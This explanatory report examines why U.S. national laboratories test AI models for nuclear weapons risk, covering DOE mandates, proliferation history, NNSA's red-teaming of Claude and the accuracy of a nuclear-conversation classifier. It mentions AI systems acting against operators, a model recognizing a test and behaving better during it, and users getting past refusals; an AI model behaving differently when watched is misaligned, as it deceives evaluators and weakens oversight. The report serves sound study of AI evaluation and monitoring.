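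The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories into the U.S. AI Safety Institute's taskforce. The department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the three weapons laboratories along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. The other seven do not design nuclear weapons, though several have extensive expertise in nuclear materials. Oak Ridge, for example, grew out of the wartime uranium program, and Idaho specializes in reactors.

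Not all the participants are nuclear experts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent an applied research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI research (PNNL, 2024). That makes sense because the group has to work out how people might misuse a chatbot as well as what they might ask it about.

The taskforce continued after the change of president and the renaming of the body that chairs it. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Membership is a weak measure of activity, and the taskforce's public record contains little about how many tests the members have run together or whether their findings have changed any company's plans.

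### What is left of the mandate

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance associated with it. Before Trump took office, LawAI, a legal research institute, had noted that he could rescind the 2024 memorandum on his first day but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. Biden's memorandum stayed in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term.

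*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, says that the old memorandum burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Neither reason concerns nuclear testing, but the replacement dropped NNSA's testing duties along with everything else, and its public text does not contain the word "nuclear".

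The new memorandum requires DOE, along with defense and intelligence agencies, to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect advanced AI, for instance from rivals who try to copy a model by training on its answers. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming. This work differs from NNSA's 2024 job because its purpose is to secure American AI technology, and nothing requires the partners to study weapons risks.

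Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities but did not mention DOE or nuclear risk. That August, the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework was still secret as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

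NNSA may have a secret duty to test AI models for nuclear risks. Trump's memorandum called for a classified annex by early September 2026, which would be a likely place for such a duty. NNSA can also continue the work without new instructions. The rescission ended a presidential order but left intact the powers that Congress has given DOE, and the Atomic Energy Act still requires the department to protect Restricted Data. But no published order now requires testing new models within 30 days or reporting to the president every year, so a future energy secretary could let the work lapse without violating one.

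### Secrets that companies may not hold

None of the presidential documents explains why weapons scientists should do this work. Jill Hruby, NNSA's administrator in 2024, gave the closest thing to an official reason in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), where she called the department unique among federal agencies in "the way we merge science and national security missions". That reason would justify almost any assignment, so the wording and timing of the mandates are better evidence of why the laboratories were asked.

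The best-supported explanation is that the law on nuclear secrets makes it hard for AI companies to test what their models know about nuclear weapons. If a model gives three different answers to a question about warhead design, a company's testers cannot tell which is right, and a weapons designer who told them would be disclosing Restricted Data. A well-chosen list of test questions can also disclose secrets by showing an outsider which details matter. A private company can hold Restricted Data only with the government's permission, using cleared staff and approved facilities, and even then it would need somebody from the weapons program to supply the correct answers.

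Three features of the mandates fit this explanation. The 2024 memorandum specifically required facilities that could use Restricted Data, and its instructions on reporting to the president cited the Atomic Energy Act. Nuclear risk was also the only subject it expressly took away from Commerce. Chemical and biological weapons can be just as frightening, but they stayed on the institute's list for unclassified testing, and no law makes information about them secret from the moment it exists.

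A private company can test AI models on chemistry, where that law is not in the way, but probably could not do the same for warhead design. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, with 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them and discussed the results with reporters. The models were right about half the time.

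Companies seem to have recognized the problem too, since Anthropic was already working with NNSA some months before the 2024 memorandum. But secrecy explains only the nuclear part of the laboratories' role. DOE also had a pilot project on chemical and biological testing, and the paragraph of the 2023 order that assigned it six kinds of threat to study does not mention Restricted Data. A more plausible reason for those assignments is the laboratories' broader scientific staff, including Livermore's specialists in pathogens and toxins.

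### Classified computers and foreign weapons programs

A company that lets the government test an unreleased model hands over one of its most valuable possessions. The tester needs computers that can run the model, protect it from theft and keep any secret answers from leaking. The weapons laboratories have such computers, and the 2024 memorandum asked for facilities of this kind. DOE's announcement about the memorandum listed "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" among what the department would provide.

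The laboratories' secure supercomputers are a good reason to think they could do the job, but a weaker reason for choosing them over everyone else. Biden's memorandum also told the National Security Agency to run classified tests of hacking abilities, so DOE was not the only candidate with secure computers. Testing a finished model also takes far less computing than training one and doesn't require a machine on the scale of El Capitan. The memorandum asked NNSA to develop a testing capability, which suggests that it did not already have a complete one. The laboratories' real but narrower advantage was that they had computers already approved for Restricted Data near people cleared to read the results.

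The laboratories may also have been asked because they have helped intelligence agencies assess other countries' nuclear programs for decades. Livermore has had a group for this work, Z Division, since 1965. Someone who has studied why real programs stalled should be better at judging whether a chatbot's answer would remove an obstacle or only repeat a textbook.

The argument is persuasive, but there is little evidence that it influenced the White House. The only clear sign of it in the 2024 memorandum is the requirement that NNSA's tests be able to use "relevant classified threat information". That phrase could refer to the laboratories' assessments of foreign programs, or to reports from intelligence agencies about terrorists. For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum made Homeland Security responsible for supplying threat information. Officials may have taken the laboratories'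 knowledge of foreign programs for granted, or that knowledge may have played no part in their decision.

### A laboratory system looking for an AI mission

The least flattering explanation is that the laboratories wanted a large role in AI and the money that would come with it. Their scientists held workshops on a major AI program in 2022 and published the results in 2023. In 2024 DOE proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a program in which the department and its 17 laboratories would try to build the world's most powerful AI systems for science, energy and national security.

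That July, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the DOE AI Act to put the proposal into law. The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, about 240 times CAISI's current annual budget, and created a program to evaluate AI's security risks. Congress did not pass it.

DOE clearly saw the testing assignment as connected to its larger ambitions. Its announcement of the 2024 memorandum listed seven duties, only two of which concerned testing. The others included building large computing facilities and speeding up permits for AI infrastructure. The announcement then promoted FASST. DOE wanted billions of dollars for AI, so it had an obvious interest in showing that AI was a matter of national security and that the department had unique expertise.

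Money was probably not the main cause, however. Biden first gave DOE its testing duties in October 2023, before the department had presented FASST or the senators had introduced their bill. Neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 memorandum provided new funds for the tests. A desire for money also does not explain why the White House gave DOE nuclear risk in particular and left much of the other testing, and the relationship with the companies, to Commerce.

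Later events also suggest that DOE did not need the testing work to win a larger AI program. In November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which created one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive* reports that the energy secretary must provide a shared platform for the program, including the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models for many scientific fields. Seven months later, Trump's memorandum gave the Genesis Mission a role in national security and ended NNSA's published duty to test models for nuclear risk.

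The laboratories may have a conflict of interest. Under the June 2026 memorandum, DOE is expected to develop AI for national security partly through partnerships with private companies. NNSA might therefore need to criticize the products of companies that DOE wants to keep as partners.

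## What do weapons scientists know about how weapons spread?

Since the 1960s, scientists at the weapons laboratories have studied what keeps a country or group from building a nuclear weapon. The information needed for a basic design has turned out to be fairly easy to get. Nuclear material is much harder to get, and making a working device from it takes skills that are hard to teach in writing. Researchers disagree about how much those skills matter, so it is hard to say how much a chatbot trained on the whole public literature could help someone build a weapon.

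### Three physicists and a library

By early 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials were asking how many other countries might follow. They called this the "Nth country" problem. That spring Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a few well-trained people, with modest effort and no secret information, could design a credible nuclear explosive (Frank 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*).

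The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. In March 1965 it added Robert Selden, an Army officer with a similar background. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had written his thesis on liquid helium. Their weapon had to be powerful enough that a few copies would give a small nation more influence abroad.

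The three physicists could use any unclassified source. When they needed an experiment or a large calculation, they described it in writing, and a committee of senior Livermore staff wrote back with its best answer. They could not discuss their ideas with the committee in person. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, managers worried that a weapons designer's raised eyebrows might give something away. The physicists also kept a list of possible leaks, which included a paperweight on a colleague's desk that they never asked about. All three held Q clearances, because anything they worked out from library books immediately became Restricted Data.

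The experimenters chose to design a Nagasaki-type plutonium bomb instead of a simpler uranium one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results. The experimenters wrote that they could have finished a uranium design much sooner.

Livermore had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took almost three. The work was largely part-time and totalled only three person-years. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory's experts assessed what the device would have done. Dobson later recalled Frank telling him that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

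A State Department notice described the design as workable, but government reviewers have withheld most of the technical conclusions. In the public part of their critique, Eby and Germain reported that Livermore's own computer programs gave different results from the experimenters' calculations, and they thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Dobson and Selden nevertheless spent months briefing officials, including some at the CIA, in the style of a television news program.

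### What the experiment left out

The three were told to assume that any material "may be fabricated in any shape", so they did not have to procure materials, produce plutonium or machine parts, which is most of the work that a real country would face. An appendix to the report put the cost of a reactor and its processing plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

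The physicists were also less ordinary than the experiment's premise suggests. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank said no, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had access to Livermore's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not know.

The three were confident in their design, but they also had the advantage of being told at the end, by experienced weapons designers, that it would probably work. A real Nth country would have had to find out for itself whether its design worked.

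### The skills that designers could not write down

Frank doubted that documents alone could spread the bomb. In the briefings, he said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but passing on understanding was much harder. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed that idea in a 1995 study, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted with light edits in *Knowing Machines*. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, diagrams or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

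The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of the physics, and that a prediction within 25% of a bomb's measured yield counted as pretty good. Designers had to judge when to trust a program, and they learned this by working beside experienced colleagues. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the subject into a classified textbook but failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic."

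The early history of the bomb supports the view that building a weapon takes much more than obtaining the material. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the rest would be easy once there was enough plutonium. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

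Countries that tried to copy an existing bomb also struggled. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, and repeated much of its work. Britain had sent more than 20 scientists to wartime Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory. The British bomb still took five years, and the atomic program's staff grew to more than 5,000, although an early plan had called for fewer than 400. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven design from China and then spent several years mastering it, though one of the sociologists' sources questioned that account.

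Iraq is the best test of whether equipment can replace skill. From the mid-1970s until the 1991 Gulf War, it bought specialized furnaces, precision instruments and computer programs relevant to weapons. It had money and plenty of computing power, but by 1991 it still had no settled, practical design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blamed a shortage of skilled people. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also delayed the program, so the case does not isolate the effect of missing skill.

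### Could the world uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because building them takes skills that die out if nobody practices or teaches them, even if the documents survive. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it, even with the old blueprints. That would take years and a large staff, so other countries might notice in time to react.

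MacKenzie and Spinardi raised several objections to their own argument. A future team would know that the bomb is possible and which approaches had worked, so it could skip many dead ends. Some of the necessary skills would also survive in the nuclear power industry and in civilian work with explosives.

First tests give mixed support to the sociologists' argument that weapons designers depend heavily on skills learned from predecessors. When the study appeared, every other country's first test seemed to have succeeded, which is surprising if the argument is right. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, although its cleared staff could read the files at Los Alamos. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, which may also explain the failures. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short of the expected yield,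 which fits the argument better than the earlier cases do.

The designers also had a reason to stress their own judgment, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. They conceded that most of their interviewees had worked on compact modern warheads, which are more sensitive to small errors than bulkier, simpler weapons.

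The sociologists' argument is hardest to defend for crude weapons. The well-documented national programs were all meant to produce a reliable arsenal, while a terrorist group with stolen material might settle for one bomb that could fail. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could build such a bomb with ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis that emphasized how many kinds of expertise the group would need. The sociologists could not rule out that such a group might succeed.

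The weapons laboratories face a milder version of the same problem, because the United States no longer conducts nuclear tests. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of NNSA, said that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment. The laboratories have since trained successors. Senior managers interviewed for the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* said that the stockpile's reliability ultimately rests on expert judgment. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats lost skill as only one part of lasting disarmament, which would also mean dismantling the institutions and supply networks behind the weapons.

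### Is information what stops a bomb maker?

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that newcomers can design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Three of them used public documents to produce a design that experts thought would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's histories suggest that some of the most important information was never in documents, since countries that already had a design still needed years and thousands of people to build a weapon.

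Much of this conflict comes from comparing different stages of weapons development. Livermore tested only whether people could design a weapon on paper. The national histories also include building the weapon and, in almost every case, producing the material for it. Public information can be enough for the paper design, but most of the work would remain.

But the two studies partly conflict. If even a basic design required years of work beside experienced designers, Dobson and Selden should have failed. Their success suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for a simple design than the interviews imply. However, nobody built their device, and the Livermore reviewers saw weaknesses that the newcomers had missed.

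An AI model that summarizes the open literature mostly saves its user research time, and that literature was already enough for three able physicists in 1964. A model that could work out why a part keeps cracking would be more worrying, because it would supply some of what people otherwise learn by practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over skills, so evidence from the 1940s or even from Iraq may lead us to underestimate what a future model could do.

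### Measuring nuclear material

Since material is the main barrier, much of the laboratories' work on proliferation involves tracking it. Safeguards are the measurements and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Los Alamos started a research program on them in 1966 under the physicist G. Robert Keepin, who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors have trained at the laboratory since about 1980.

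Inspectors need to find out what is in a sealed container without opening it. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can identify the material and help show how enriched it is. Plutonium also releases neutrons in small bursts when its atoms split on their own. Los Alamos developed counters that pick out neutrons arriving almost together, which helps inspectors estimate how much plutonium a container holds.

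Inspectors then compare the measurements with the plant's books. The material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

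Weapons scientists would ask whether an AI model helps someone obtain nuclear material or hide its loss. Help with falsifying a particular plant's records might make both easier. A clear explanation of how fission works doesn't help with these tasks, even if it sounds alarming.

### Judging other countries' programs

The laboratories also help intelligence agencies work out what foreign programs can do. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and analysis by Los Alamos and other laboratories showed that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

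Intelligence work also involves deciding what a purchase is for, and technical experts can judge a component correctly but still misjudge the plans of the government buying it. In 2001 the CIA concluded that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. DOE's centrifuge specialists, chiefly at Oak Ridge, thought the tubes poorly suited to that purpose and noticed that they matched those used in a rocket Iraq already made. The specialists were right, but DOE's intelligence office still agreed in October 2002 that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such revival.

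Western agencies can also overlook old methods. Before 1991, they largely missed Iraq's attempt to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a technique the United States had used during World War II and then mostly abandoned as inefficient. Iraq had enough spare electricity to use it despite the inefficiency.

Evaluators applying this experience to an AI model would ask whether the step the model makes easier has ever delayed a real weapons program. The Iraqi case is also a reason to check whether the model steers users toward crude methods that experts no longer take seriously.

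### Securing what the Soviet Union left behind

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left its nuclear material and weapons scientists in a country that could barely pay the scientists. In February 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore visited their Russian counterparts in cities that had been closed to foreigners. Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet effort to copy the American bomb, was one of their hosts.

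Soviet nuclear security had relied on guards, closed cities and close surveillance of staff, and much less on measuring nuclear material. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by taking a little at a time. The institute's accounts allowed for small processing losses, so nobody noticed. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with acquaintances suspected of another theft. The amount was far too small for a bomb, but a more patient thief might have taken more.

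In 1994 DOE's laboratories began working directly with Russian institutes to install detectors, better locks and computerized accounts, starting with a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. A separate center, funded by the United States, the European Union, Japan and others, paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, which the governments hoped would keep them from selling their skills abroad. It is hard to know how many would have done so. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where aspiring weapon states find their workforce if they are not hiring unemployed Soviet designers, and civilian nuclear programs are one likely source. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014.

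The laboratories learned from this work to consider what materials and skills a person already has. Advice on handling uranium is of little use to someone who has none, but it could greatly help an engineer with access to a uranium storeroom, or a group that has bought uranium but has no engineer. A test that treats every user of an AI model as a beginner would miss this difference.

### Finding the limiting step

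These skills all help identify the limiting step, the part of a project that determines when or whether it succeeds. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, several kinds of specialist, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a huge project, and somewhere to build and test a device. An AI model could help a lot with one of these without changing the outcome if the limiting step is another.

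A country might need eight years to produce the fissile material for a bomb and three years to design and build the other parts, with both efforts starting at the same time. If AI cuts the three years to one, the country still waits eight years for its bomb. For a group that has stolen the material, the same help saves two years. A measured uplift in one task therefore shows how much the danger has grown only if we also know who the user is and what else they lack.

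The limiting step also differs between weapons. In biology, the starting materials are often easy to find, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that practical skill is often the main barrier.

### Where the expertise is thin

Only ten countries are known or widely believed to have built nuclear weapons, and all of them did so without today's AI. Laboratory scientists can explain what slowed those programs, but they can't infer from so few cases how quickly a determined team with a very capable AI assistant could build a weapon.

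Their experience is also a poor guide to controlling AI models themselves. If 8 kilograms of plutonium disappear from a store, there is a shortfall for inspectors to find. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and the thief can make a thousand more copies at little cost. Los Alamos and the other laboratories employ computer security specialists who understand this problem, but the laboratories' decades of weighing and counting nuclear material give them no special advantage in solving it.

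Weapons scientists have even less experience with AI systems that act against their operators. The nearest equivalent is probably Sandia's work on coded locks that stop unauthorized people from setting off a warhead, but a warhead does not try to get around its own locks. Designers could also trust a bomb to behave the same way whether or not they were measuring it. An AI system may be able to recognize a test and behave better during it, a problem that nuclear testing did not prepare the laboratories for.

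## How do the laboratories test whether AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon?

In April 2024 NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. This is the best-documented case of government weapons experts testing a commercial AI model. Anthropic has explained how the work was organized and released figures for a monitoring tool that came out of it, but neither party has published what the experts learned about the models.

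### Claude on a top secret computer

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the tests public in November 2024. NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, then moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced that June. The pilot program was to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud-computing business to prepare Claude for government use. The company believed nobody had run a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

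Questions typed into the ordinary version of Claude go to commercial servers. This is a problem for a weapons expert even if Claude refuses to answer, because the expert's questions could themselves be Restricted Data, as could any assessment of the answers. On computers approved for classified information, NNSA's staff can ask specific questions, compare the answers with classified facts and record the mistakes without Anthropic's engineers seeing any of it. They don't need to give Claude any classified documents to do this.

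NNSA staff did the questioning for about a year. Wendin Smith, who led the agency's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, told Axios that AI was "at the top of the agenda in so many of our conversations". Anthropic later also thanked "DOE national laboratories" without naming them, so it is unclear how much of the work Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia did. Scientists from all three laboratories probably at least helped judge the answers.

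The questions and scoring are secret. Any such test has to establish whether an answer is correct and whether it gives the user more than a good library would. A confident but wrong answer might delay a bomb maker. Testers also need to distinguish the information a model has from the information it will provide. For its own biology tests, Anthropic often uses "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which lack the training that makes the public version refuse. It is unclear from public accounts whether NNSA received such a version. If it tested only the public one, a reassuring result might mean either that Claude lacked the information or that it refused to provide it. Someone who found a way past the refusals would benefit only in the second case.

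### One paragraph of results

AI developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, has about a dozen pages on biological weapons and one paragraph on nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic says there that it does not run its own tests for nuclear risks and does not publish NNSA's results. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance".

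The biology pages give test results, but there are no such figures for nuclear weapons. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 on a long planning task involving an influenza virus, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. In another trial, people who used the model did about twice as well as people who did not, but experts thought none of the resulting plans was likely to succeed.

Anthropic's safety policy at the time set a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of it, relying on outside partners for the nuclear part. The public therefore has to trust Anthropic's conclusion, even though the company saw only a summary of the nuclear evidence.

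The paragraph shows that the testing continued after the pilot program ended. It also dates the formal partnership from February 2024, two months earlier than Anthropic's other accounts do. The agreement may have come before the first tests.

### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, for conversations about nuclear technology. It works much like an email spam filter. Its job is to separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic and NNSA built it in stages:

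1. Drawing on its year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that a conversation might be dangerous. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

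Anthropic produced synthetic test prompts instead of taking prompts from users. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* cites a company spokesperson as saying that there were more than 300 and that Anthropic used them to protect privacy. NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to show NNSA its customers' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts that both could examine.

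The list was probably the most valuable product of the collaboration, because it let people without clearances act on what weapons experts know. But Anthropic could not build the classifier to look for subjects that were too sensitive to list.

The testing method could make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic derived the prompts from the same expert guidance it used to build the classifier, so a real user with an unusual approach might be harder to recognize. The company also adjusted the classifier after seeing its mistakes. It did not say whether the final scores came from new prompts, and a classifier usually does better on examples its designers have used to correct it.

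### What does 96% accuracy mean?

In the preliminary test, the classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and mislabeled the other 5.2% as harmless, but it raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported these errors the wrong way round and later carried a correction.

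Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages give a rough answer. If *c* is the share of concerning prompts, then

0.948 × *c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 0.962

which makes *c* about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only 80 harmless ones.

Unlike this mixture, real conversations are almost all harmless, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier works. If one conversation in a million were concerning, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9999% of the time but would miss every concerning one.

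A more useful number is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the share of conversations that are concerning (*p*), the share of those that the classifier catches (*d*) and the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake (*f*):

correct share of alerts = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table applies this to 100 million conversations. It keeps Anthropic's detection rate of 94.8% and tries two false alarm rates.

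| | 1 false alarm per 100 harmless conversations | 1 false alarm per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 95 | 95 |
| Missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | about 1,000,000 | about 100 |
| Correct share of alerts | about 1 in 10,500 | about 1 in 2 |
| Overall accuracy | about 99% | about 99.9999% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would be more accurate overall than it was in Anthropic's test, but reviewers would have to go through about 10,500 flagged conversations to find one that was correctly flagged. Even with a false alarm rate of one in a million, about half the alerts would be wrong.

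Anthropic's test produced no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but that is far too few prompts to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. If the true rate were 3.7%, 80 harmless prompts would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an error, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the test could not have ruled out a rate of about 1%, which produces a million false alarms in the example. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, Anthropic would have needed about 3 million harmless prompts and no false alarms. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations that resembled the prompts.

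The figure of one in a million is an assumption, because Anthropic describes nuclear conversations only as "rare but high-stakes". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include cyberattacks, biology and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The report consists of case studies, so it cannot rule out nuclear cases, but it suggests that they are uncommon. If they are rarer than one in a million, an even smaller share of the alerts will be correct.

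### Real users asked about the news

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic as an experiment. The classifier soon raised false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A few hundred invented prompts are likely to miss this kind of error, because the people writing them would have had to anticipate the news.

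Anthropic's other monitoring tools corrected these mistakes. The company uses "hierarchical summarization", in which a system reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that the users were talking about current events. A second check like this can make a classifier usable even if it raises many false alarms. In the example with a million false alarms, a review that cleared 999 of every 1,000 without dismissing any real cases would leave about 1,000 false alarms and 95 correct alerts, few enough for a small team to read. Anthropic has not published the real figures for either step, so its statement that the classifier "performed well" on actual traffic is hard to assess.

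The only real detections Anthropic described came from its own red-teamers, who set off the classifier during routine tests with deliberately alarming prompts. They did not know it was active, so this is better evidence than a planned demonstration. However, a tester who is trying to sound dangerous may be easier to detect than someone trying to look like a student.

The classifier's 5.2% miss rate may matter less than it seems, because a person planning a weapon would probably have many conversations with Claude. If the misses were independent, the classifier would miss all of the first three only about once in 7,000 times. The actual chance would be higher because one person's questions tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses the first conversation is more likely to miss the next.

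### Are the tests worth doing?

Skeptics can point out that the basic physics of the bomb dates from the 1940s and that much of it is public. In the 1960s, the three young physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design from open sources, and a chatbot cannot supply the plutonium to build one. Anthropic also trains Claude largely on public text, with no sign that it uses classified documents, so one would not expect the model to have memorized any secrets. On this view, NNSA spent a year testing whether Claude would reveal secrets it did not have, and a clean result would prove little about Anthropic's precautions.

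That is a good argument against worrying about textbook answers, but a weaker one against worrying about a model that can reason, because Restricted Data can come from public facts, as the three physicists' design did. A model might do something similar by combining scattered papers. The Claude models of 2024 were probably not very good at this, but newer ones are much better at scientific reasoning, so the case for testing is stronger now than when NNSA began.

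Specialists outside the AI companies also take the possibility seriously. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) wrote about the meeting in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* and called for changes in how governments handle both risks. The specialists' concern counts against the idea that the AI industry invented the question, though it is not evidence that Claude can help build a bomb.

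Secrecy is the harder objection to answer, because nobody outside the government can check whether NNSA asked good questions or whether Claude's answers were dangerous. Publishing the questions and answers might help the people the tests are meant to stop, and NNSA is at least independent of Anthropic's management. These are fair reasons to withhold the questions and answers, but not everything else. NNSA could probably state how many models it has tested and whether any of them gave significant help beyond the open literature. A one-line verdict on hundreds of secret questions would reveal very little about any one of them. Without it, the public cannot tell whether the tests found anything alarming.

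The tests are also good publicity. A company whose product needs checking by nuclear weapons experts appears to have built something powerful and to be handling it responsibly, which is useful when selling to governments. Axios reported the first tests a week after Anthropic had joined with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to U.S. intelligence agencies. Still, Anthropic disclosed the missed cases and the false alarms over the Middle East, which it would have left out of a pure advertisement. The commercial motive is a reason to discount the company's general praise for the classifier, but not much of a reason to doubt the specific numbers, which are fairly modest and which NNSA helped check.

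The red-teaming is easier to defend than the claims made for the classifier. NNSA has a responsibility to know whether widely available software can produce nuclear secrets, and testing the software with questions is the obvious way to find out. Even a finding that Claude offers no meaningful help would be useful, because officials could then focus on other dangers.

### What about the other companies?

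Much less is public about tests of other developers' models for nuclear risk. OpenAI's best-known agreement with the weapons laboratories is for the laboratories to use its models. In January 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the company said it would make its models available to about 15,000 laboratory scientists and install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Some of the work would involve reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety.

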